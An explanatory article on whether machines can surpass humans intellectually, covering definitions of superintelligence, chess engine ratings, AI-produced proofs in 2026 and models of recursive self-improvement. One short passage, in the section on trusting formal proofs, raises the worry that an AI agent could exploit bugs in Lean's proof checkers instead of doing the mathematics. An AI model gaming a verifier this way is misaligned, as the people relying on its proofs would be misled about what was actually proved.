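# Limits to superhuman intellectual and creative performance: do prediction and computation bound machines?

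## What would it mean for a machine to surpass humans?

Superhuman performance at a task means doing it better than the best humans. Machines have been superhuman at arithmetic for generations and at chess for decades. Since the middle of the twentieth century, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether machines could become superhuman at all intellectual and creative work, from proving theorems to running a company to writing novels. Those who expect performance far beyond today's human level usually imagine either machines that improve their own design or people who extend their thinking with tools, AI assistants, brain interfaces or biological change. Those who doubt it often argue that nobody can predict the future perfectly, that many computations would outlast the universe, and that creative work seems to follow no rule a machine could apply.

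Whether such limits do the job depends on what "surpass" means, and writers on the subject have set the bar at very different heights.

### Three definitions

The statistician Irving John Good gave the oldest standard definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must surpass every individual human, so it has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good inferred that an intelligence explosion would follow, in which machines rapidly become more capable by improving machine design.

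In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that "of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" is a weaker requirement than Good's "all", since a machine can qualify even if some person still does better at a few things. But "humans" could mean typical people, the best people, or many people working together.

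*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, removes most of that vagueness. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) must reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that one problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must also do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A program that excels in a single domain, such as AlphaGo in the game of Go, doesn't count as an ASI.

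People with better tools can do more, so a benchmark of "what humans can achieve" rises every year unless the tools are fixed. In the extreme case, a large enough group could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. Limiting the group to 2010 tools and ten years rules this out. Comparing the ASI with a group rather than one person also keeps the comparison fair, because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

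### Which humans?

Suppose a machine solves differential equations about as well as a good doctoral student, only faster. It far surpasses the median person, who can't solve any, but not the best specialist. It is even further from matching an organised research group, whose members can divide up a problem and catch each other's mistakes. Whether it surpasses a person with tools depends on the tools, since a student with good mathematical software might do just as well.

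The same machine can be superhuman compared with one expert and unremarkable compared with a large organised group. Many disputes about whether AI has "passed" humans are really about which comparison to use, so a claim of superhuman performance needs to state which one it makes.

If a machine is compared with a person whose tools include the machine itself, it can't surpass that person, who can always hand in the machine's answer unchanged. At most, the machine can make the person's contribution worthless. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They set it aside, partly because the standard may be much higher, and partly because people could easily forget that somebody still has to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

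### Imperfect is not the same as beatable

People who argue from limits tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that machines cannot be perfect. A much stronger claim is that they cannot beat humans. Between these is the claim that machines might beat humans, but never by much.

The first of these can be true while the others are false, because humans are not perfect either. How far a machine can surpass humans at a task depends on the headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. If the headroom is large, a machine can fall well short of perfection and still be far better than anyone alive, but if there is none, even a perfect machine can only match the best humans.

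Perfect play is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to surpass people. Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles, shows why it is not sufficient. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes the rule for perfect play. A player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, one above the other, and if every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is losing. Engineers had built a machine that played Nim perfectly by 1950, but anyone who learns the rule and has a pencil can play perfectly too, so the machine could never surpass that person.

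Chess is the opposite case. Claude Shannon noted that, with best play on both sides, every chess position is won for White, won for Black or drawn. A machine could find out which by following every line of play to its end and then working backwards. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly $10^3$ possibilities. Shannon therefore estimated that there are $(10^3)^{40} = 10^{120}$ possible games of 40 moves by each side. At one line per microsecond, he wrote, the machine would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. The calculation actually gives about $10^{106}$ years, and a machine a billion billion times faster would still need about $10^{88}$ years.

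A table listing the right move for every position would be smaller, because there are only about $10^{43}$ positions, but it would still be too large to build. Nobody has found a shortcut for chess like the binary rule for Nim either, so perfect play from the starting position is out of reach in practice.

Machines can play chess better than people without winning every game. Edgar Allan Poe argued that a human must be operating the Maelzel Automaton, a supposed chess-playing machine exhibited in the nineteenth century, because it sometimes lost. A human was in fact hiding inside, but Shannon called the argument a non sequitur because Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally.

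### How far ahead the engines are

As of November 2026, the strongest chess program running on ordinary processors was Stockfish, with an estimated rating of about 3650 on one computer rating list. The highest-rated human, Magnus Carlsen, had a rating of 2804 in December 2026 and was the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg. His peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has reached.

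Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. An older handbook text of the International Chess Federation, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives a formula that closely approximates its official tables:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Here $D$ is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and $P$ is the share of the points the player should expect to score. For a player rated 700 points below the opponent, $D = -700$ and the exponent is 1.75. Ten to the power 1.75 is about 56, so $P$ is about 1/57, or 1.75%. That is equivalent to three or four draws and no wins in a hundred games. The gap between 3650 and 2804 is 846 points, which gives an expected score of about 0.8%, or roughly three draws in two hundred games. The official tables round more coarsely. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped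 the 400 point rule* gives an example in which a grandmaster rated 750 points above an opponent has an expected score of exactly 100%.

These ratings need to be read with caution because a rating measures a player against others in the same pool, and engines now earn theirs almost entirely against other engines. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, calls them "Celo", for computer Elo, on the grounds that no realistic human figure has existed since engines became superhuman. Ratings also differ between pools. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports Stockfish 18 at 4093 on a list for one variant of chess and 3829 on a list for another.

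The engine would still be far stronger than the best human even if its rating of 3650 were 400 points too high on the human scale, which would be a very large error. The gap would shrink to 446 rating points, and the best human could expect to score about 7% of the points in games against it.

There is also a little direct evidence. In August 2014 Stockfish played a short match against Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world. Nakamura had the help of an older engine, Rybka, for two games, and played the other two with the white pieces and a one-pawn head start. Stockfish won each half by 1.5 to 0.5 without using its opening book or endgame tables. Four games prove little by themselves, but in this match a strong human with tools lost to a machine far weaker than today's.

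Chess engines are not perfect, however. Programmers have computed tables of perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces, so anyone can check an engine's moves against them. In the final of a 2019 knockout cup for engines, Stockfish blundered in a seven-piece ending that the tables give as a draw, and lost to Leela Chess Zero.

The steady improvement of engines is further evidence of this. In 3,000 games that Pohl ran between versions, Stockfish 16, from June 2023, scored only 36.9% of the points against Stockfish 19, from September 2026. That result shows that Stockfish 16 could have played better, though Pohl's openings are designed to avoid draws and so make small differences look bigger.

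It is harder to say how much better chess play could get. On the slowest time setting of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 221 points between November 2016 and September 2020, rising from 3309 to 3530, then only 135 more by January 2026, when it reached 3665. Engines may be approaching perfect play, or they may now draw so often that ratings no longer reflect their improvement. Ratings alone can't settle which, but the answer hardly matters for the comparison with humans, because the best human is hundreds of points below an engine that is itself imperfect.

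Chess shows that machines can beat people by a lot even when perfect play is out of reach. It doesn't follow that every other task leaves as much room to improve on human performance. Diplomacy, for example, lacks the sharply defined moves and goal that were part of why Shannon picked chess.

### Three questions for any limit

Anyone who argues that some limit will stop machines from surpassing people has to establish whether the limit is real, whether it restricts machines more than people, and how much room it leaves above human performance.

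Some proposed limits on machine performance are theorems, some are unproved hypotheses that experts believe, and some are impressions of what machines could do in a particular year.

The second distinction is between common limits and other limits. A common limit applies to humans and machines alike, so it does not by itself keep machines at the human level. The size of the chess tree is one example, since neither a grandmaster nor a machine can search $10^{120}$ lines. Genewein and colleagues list others, including the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, the finite precision of measurements and the existence of questions that no algorithm can answer. By contrast, a machine without access to a laboratory faces a limit that a human chemist does not. Such a limit could keep machines below the human level for a while, but it depends on circumstances that people could change.

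A limit shared by humans and machines need not constrain them equally. Faster hardware lets an AI system think faster, hold more in working memory and run more copies of itself, as Genewein and colleagues point out, while a brain can't scale in the same way. If a problem needs a lot of computation, people may reach their limit before machines do.

Most of the disagreement is about how much room there is to improve on the best human performance. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count collectives of AI systems. They are equally firm that an artificial superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they concede that it is hard to tell from the fundamental limits they list whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. That requires examining the task itself to judge how close the best people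 already are to the best possible performance.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

It is much easier to tell whether a machine has surpassed humans at some tasks than at others. A verifiable task is one whose answers can be checked mechanically. Writing a formal proof is the clearest example, because a computer program can check each step, whether a human or a machine wrote it. An open-ended task, such as writing a novel, has no agreed mechanical check. Most of what people mean by good judgement is also open-ended.

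In a 1950 paper, Shannon listed possible future machines, including some "capable of logical deduction" and others "capable of orchestrating a melody". Shannon remarked that solutions to such problems range in quality from best to worst, rather than being simply right or wrong. Shannon added that a machine that designed good electrical filters would be worth having even if its filters were not always the best possible.

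Chess is an intermediate case. Nobody can verify that a given move is the best one, except in endgames covered by tablebases. But the rules determine who won, and enough games between two players will show which is stronger. So we can measure superiority at chess without knowing what perfect play is.

Readers can compare two novels, but they disagree, and their preferences shift with fashion and with what they believe about the author. It isn't clear that "the best possible novel" means anything. If it doesn't, there is no fixed upper limit from which to measure headroom. A machine could still surpass people by writing books that most readers prefer to the best human ones. But the evidence would have to come from human judges, and a machine whose work went beyond what they could appreciate might get no credit for it.

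The distinction also affects how machines become good at a task. A system can make thousands of attempts and learn from the successful ones if its work can be checked quickly and reliably. When the only check is a person's opinion, someone must spend time reading each attempt, and the system may learn to please the reader instead of writing well.

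## How far have machines surpassed people in intellectual work?

As of December 2026, the clearest cases of machines outdoing people at intellectual work come from mathematics. AI systems settled hundreds of open problems that year, and in November one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of all. Such achievements are also easy to confirm because formal proofs can be verified. Results are more mixed in other kinds of work, and models that prove hard theorems still sometimes fail on questions most people find easy.

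### Five results in six months

The first result to impress leading mathematicians came in May. It answered a question that Paul Erdős raised in 1946: given $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives roughly $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. Because $c/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the total grows only slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

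OpenAI asked an internal language model, trained for general reasoning, whether Erdős was right, and the model proved that he wasn't. It built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space, where extra symmetries put more pairs of points at the same distance, and then mapped them back onto the plane. The work ran to hundreds of pages, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Several mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers of Cambridge and Daniel Litt of Toronto, checked the proof by reading it, though OpenAI showed them only an edited version of the model's reasoning. One of them, Will Sawin, has since found an even better arrangement.

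Over the summer, AI companies increasingly supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel, a small piece of its code, starts from basic logical axioms and checks that the argument has no gaps. In August OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten results, each on a question open for at least a decade. One constructed a non-sofic group, which finite permutations cannot approximate, settling whether such groups exist. Generating all ten solutions cost an estimated $2,000 at public prices, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*.

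The next result took far more computation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could determine whether their solutions always stay well behaved. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that they do not, because a fluid that starts out smooth and is pushed only by smooth forces can reach infinite speed at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that work autonomously and message one another, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

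If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion output tokens (fragments of text) for the Navier–Stokes problem, out of about 300 billion for all the problems it tried in the project. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with an OpenAI researcher's estimate of "several million".

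On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results on open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium public service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. This time OpenAI did not use thousands of agents working together. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the model usually got a single prompt. The prompt told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

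One of the October results was a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers $s$ with real part above 1, the function is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of $s$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, every zero of the function has real part exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros control how closely the primes follow their expected distribution. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that got thinner and thinner higher up the complex plane. OpenAI's model ruled out every zero with real part above 7/8.

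Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an internal version of the company's model Claude to complete the proof of the full hypothesis. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean.

### How to trust a proof that nobody has read

The Lean kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so it would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after Alpöge's release, therefore describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly the Mathlib statement. Several proof checkers, written in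 different programming languages, accepted the proof.

By then, people worried about bugs in the checkers themselves. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and in 2026 people discovered a cluster of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Joachim Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked to. He wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

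### Nine per cent of 4,000

We can't judge ability well from a list of successes unless we also know how many attempts failed. OpenAI reported posing about 4,000 problems for the October release, so the 372 results amount to 9.3% of them. Leech and colleagues count 63% of the results as complete solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, which means the model fully solved about 234 problems, or roughly 6% of those posed. They note that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The later problems may have been harder, but it's hard to tell what the drop means without knowing how the company chose each set.

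The 9% figure may be too low, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the model may have solved other problems. It may instead be too high, because only about 42% of the results had a Lean proof within days of the release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. None of the three withdrawn had a Lean proof. More errors may turn up among the unformalised results, but probably not enough to change the overall conclusion, since about 156 results were formalised.

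Even 6% is a remarkable rate by human standards. Every problem on the list was one that mathematicians had failed to solve, in many cases over decades, and the model typically had one prompt and a few hours. No individual mathematician has come near 234 such solutions in a few weeks, and probably no university department has either.

The more serious gap is that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out. If the failures were random, more attempts might solve many of these problems, but if they were concentrated on problems that need new theory, they would reveal a weakness that the published successes don't show.

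### Did the machines have new ideas?

Mathematicians who accept the proofs still disagree about how original they are. The early doubts were reasonable. In late 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI had proved a conjecture, Erdős problem 124. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős's problems, replied that the solution was short and relatively easy, and might have been in the training data, according to *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) in the Taiwanese magazine 科學人. In January 2026 some mathematicians said that another AI solution to an Erdős problem resembled earlier human work, according to a later report in TechSpot.

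The unit distance proof was much harder to dismiss. It would have merited publication in a top journal if people had found it alone, and Gowers wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to that standard. But the experts observed that it used known tools in a way that was new for this problem. Most people who worked on the conjecture had believed it and tried to prove it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the experts who checked the answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. She also complained that the model had used ideas very similar to published ones without crediting them. Litt suspected that the model had been lucky to land on a problem where the experts had missed something, though he guessed that such problems are not rare.

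Litt's guess has held up well. One success might be luck, but hundreds of results across most of mathematics can't all be.

Machines may still depend on human ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. They constructed an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", and combined them into a solution that blows up. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so the result did not answer the prize question. OpenAI's agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

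The October result on the zeta function was similar. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said it used many things people had toyed with but lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together", as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports.

Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In August Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a related theorem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. In October, 35 days before Alpöge's announcement, Tao suggested that a proof might come around 2050.

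Tao was very wrong about the timing, but he may have been right about what a proof would require. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an analogous problem about function fields. That method relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function vanishes at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, using $\sqrt{X}$ of them for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge says this suggestion alone would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

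That sounds like a new connection of the kind Tao had in mind. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the October result. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, however, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He likens Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, says it's too early to know how much of the proof is conceptual breakthrough and how much is existing technique.

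If the sceptics are right that all of these proofs needed only known methods and great persistence, then known methods could reach much further than anyone had taken them, and there was a lot of room to surpass the best human performance even without new theory. Persistence is also an advantage. Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto said of the unit distance proof that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. Originality matters more for future progress, because a machine that only recombines existing theory will eventually run out of problems that existing theory can solve.

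### Proof and understanding

Some of the unease is about human understanding and AI's role in mathematics rather than originality. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Maynard was delighted by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that AI companies were closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding, and more than 8,000 colleagues added their names.

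Machines have not clearly surpassed people at explaining mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge on the Euler equations for frictionless fluids, called the first AI-written proof he saw "the most horrendous I have ever read". According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026), Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls digestion, which includes exposition and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Even within mathematics, the evidence for superhuman performance covers finding proofs but not explaining them, an open-ended task because proof-checking software can't check whether an explanation is illuminating.

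### Which mathematicians have machines surpassed?

The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* that, according to Gowers, AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within 2026. Yates (2026) argues in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI has now overtaken humans in mathematics.

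Kit Yates seems to be right about finding proofs when machines are compared with any one expert. Comparing them with a large organised group is harder. Wood's remark suggests that a team of specialists could have matched the unit distance result if somebody had given them the right question. Most open problems have never had such a team, because mathematicians choose their own topics and usually work in small groups. The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that machines surpass a group, since generations of mathematicians tried to prove it. But Alpöge guided the work, so the achievement belongs to an expert working with a machine.

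A human proof may also be on the way. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge's announcement, after nearly twelve years of work without AI. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible. If Masullo completes the proof, he will have shown that one very determined person could prove the hypothesis without AI. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to his proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November.

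### Strong at the top, unreliable at the bottom

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The evaluation organisation METR tries to measure ability on a common scale, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run a model on the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time $t$:

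$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

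A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it cannot reliably do three days' work. With $\beta = 1$, chosen only for illustration, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long, or just under seven hours.

Models with a horizon of 27 hours can help to settle problems that resisted people for decades, partly because a mathematician needs only one success. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, then 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one proof and 500 give over 99%. Lean can easily discard the failures. Somebody who asks an AI system for legal advice has no such filter and must rely on the typical answer.

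Kelly and colleagues at Google examined models' typical answers in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning reduced them much less than it reduced errors on text. The results show that a model can be superhuman at its best and still be less dependable than an ordinary person on simple questions, but they don't show how often models slip on everyday questions, because the team started from known failures.

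Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. If they are right about the chasm, the mathematical results of 2026 are a poor guide to how well machines can run a company or negotiate a treaty.

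## Could self-improving machines keep pulling ahead?

AI research is intellectual work too. Much of it is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which suits machines well. If AI systems can do that research, they might build better systems, which might build better ones still, and machines' lead in mathematics could spread to other fields. Whether this process would speed up or gradually stop depends on a premise that Good left implicit in 1965.

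### Good's argument

One way to lay out Good's case for an intelligence explosion is as follows:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every individual human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So that machine will be able to design a better machine than any person could.
4. The better machine can design a still better one, and so on, and each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to keep the process accelerating.
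5. So machine ability will rise explosively and leave human ability far behind.

The first three premises guarantee only one better machine, so the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow depends on premise 4. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better still, and each later gain is half the one before. However long the series runs, no machine in it will be more than about 21% better than the first.

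Premise 1, on the other hand, is stronger than the argument needs. A machine that was good at AI research and mediocre at diplomacy could still start the process. AI does not have to do all the work, either. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from minor AI help with human research to full automation.

### The growth equation

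Economists and forecasters often express premise 4 as an equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the machines' ability, $t$ is time, and $dA/dt$ is the rate of improvement. The positive constant $k$ sets the pace, and $r$ describes how strongly present ability affects further progress. If $r$ is below 1, doubling $A$ less than doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is slower than exponential. If $r$ equals 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and $A$ reaches infinity in a finite time, at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

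For example, let $k = 1$ and let $A$ start at 1. Climbing from $A$ to $A + dA$ takes a time of $dA/A^r$, so the whole climb to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_1^\infty \frac{dA}{A^r}$$

With $r = 1.2$, the integral is $1/0.2$, so $A$ blows up after 5 units of time. With $r = 1$, reaching a level $A$ takes $\ln A$ units, which increases without limit, so $A$ never blows up. The table shows $A$ at several times.

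| Time | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |

At time 1, the three processes are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. Ord points out more generally that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out a blow-up, because slow growth can become much faster later.

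Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinite ability. The equation could still be a good description if ability rose by many orders of magnitude before something stopped the growth.

### Where the exponent comes from

The value of $r$ depends on how research works, and Ord derives it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

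In Jones's model, $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda = 0.7$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The positive number $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on $A$ is $1 - \beta$, which is less than 1, so technology can't even grow exponentially. Jones attributed technology's past exponential growth to exponential population growth.

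AI changes this because better technology can directly supply more researchers. Let $A$ now be the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people, and let $C$ be the amount of computing hardware available to them. Making the systems twice as efficient allows twice as many to run on the same chips, so $L = CA$. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

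If the hardware stays fixed, $\delta C^\lambda$ is a constant $k$, and $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth runs away when $r > 1$, so $\lambda$ must be greater than $\beta$, and the extra researchers must more than make up for the harder ideas. With $\lambda = 0.7$, for example, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives $r = 1.2$ and a $\beta$ of 0.9 gives $r = 0.8$.

In this model the number of workers keeps growing but their intelligence does not, so Ord calls it an efficiency explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that beats people at everything. Much recent progress came from training on tasks with checkable answers, and performance might level off on tasks without them.

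### Faster than exponential, without a runaway

Ord makes two corrections to this standard picture. The first is that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Any $r$ above 1 leads to a singularity in the power-law equation, but that is peculiar to power laws. If the rate of improvement is $A \log A$ instead, ability grows doubly exponentially. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every moment. Ord thinks this could happen if the number of AI researchers grew with $A$ and each became slightly more productive as their numbers rose.

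The second correction matters more. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to train a model, use it for research and then train the next one. Ord calls the time needed to go round this loop once the generation time. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ is the improvement it brings, a blow-up requires that

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

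In other words, infinitely many cycles must fit into a finite time, and the total improvement must grow without limit. The first condition fails if cycles have a minimum length, no matter how large the improvements are.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they take one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and from then on their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

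Ruling out a singularity offers little reassurance. Ord describes a process in which the $n$th cycle takes $1/n$ units of time and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. $A$ never becomes infinite in finite time, because the cycle times $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ have no finite sum. But if the first cycle takes a year and $A$ starts at 1, $A$ will have 620 digits after little more than two years. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, as Ord notes, since AI that made research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress each year.

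### Where the process would stop

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements can take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software through which it uses tools. But that software is a tiny part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest circuits on chips could take decades.

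He finds it plausible that growth would start at the exponential pace of human research, accelerate as AI took over, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. It could level off for several reasons:

- Intelligence has limits of its own. Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Resources are finite. A system confined to the solar system has one star to draw on, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
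- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its hardware than some other kind of algorithm would.
- Training data contain little about skills that people don't put into words, so even a very intelligent system might have no way to learn some of them.
- Defects in the first self-improving system might stall the process before it reached any of these ceilings.

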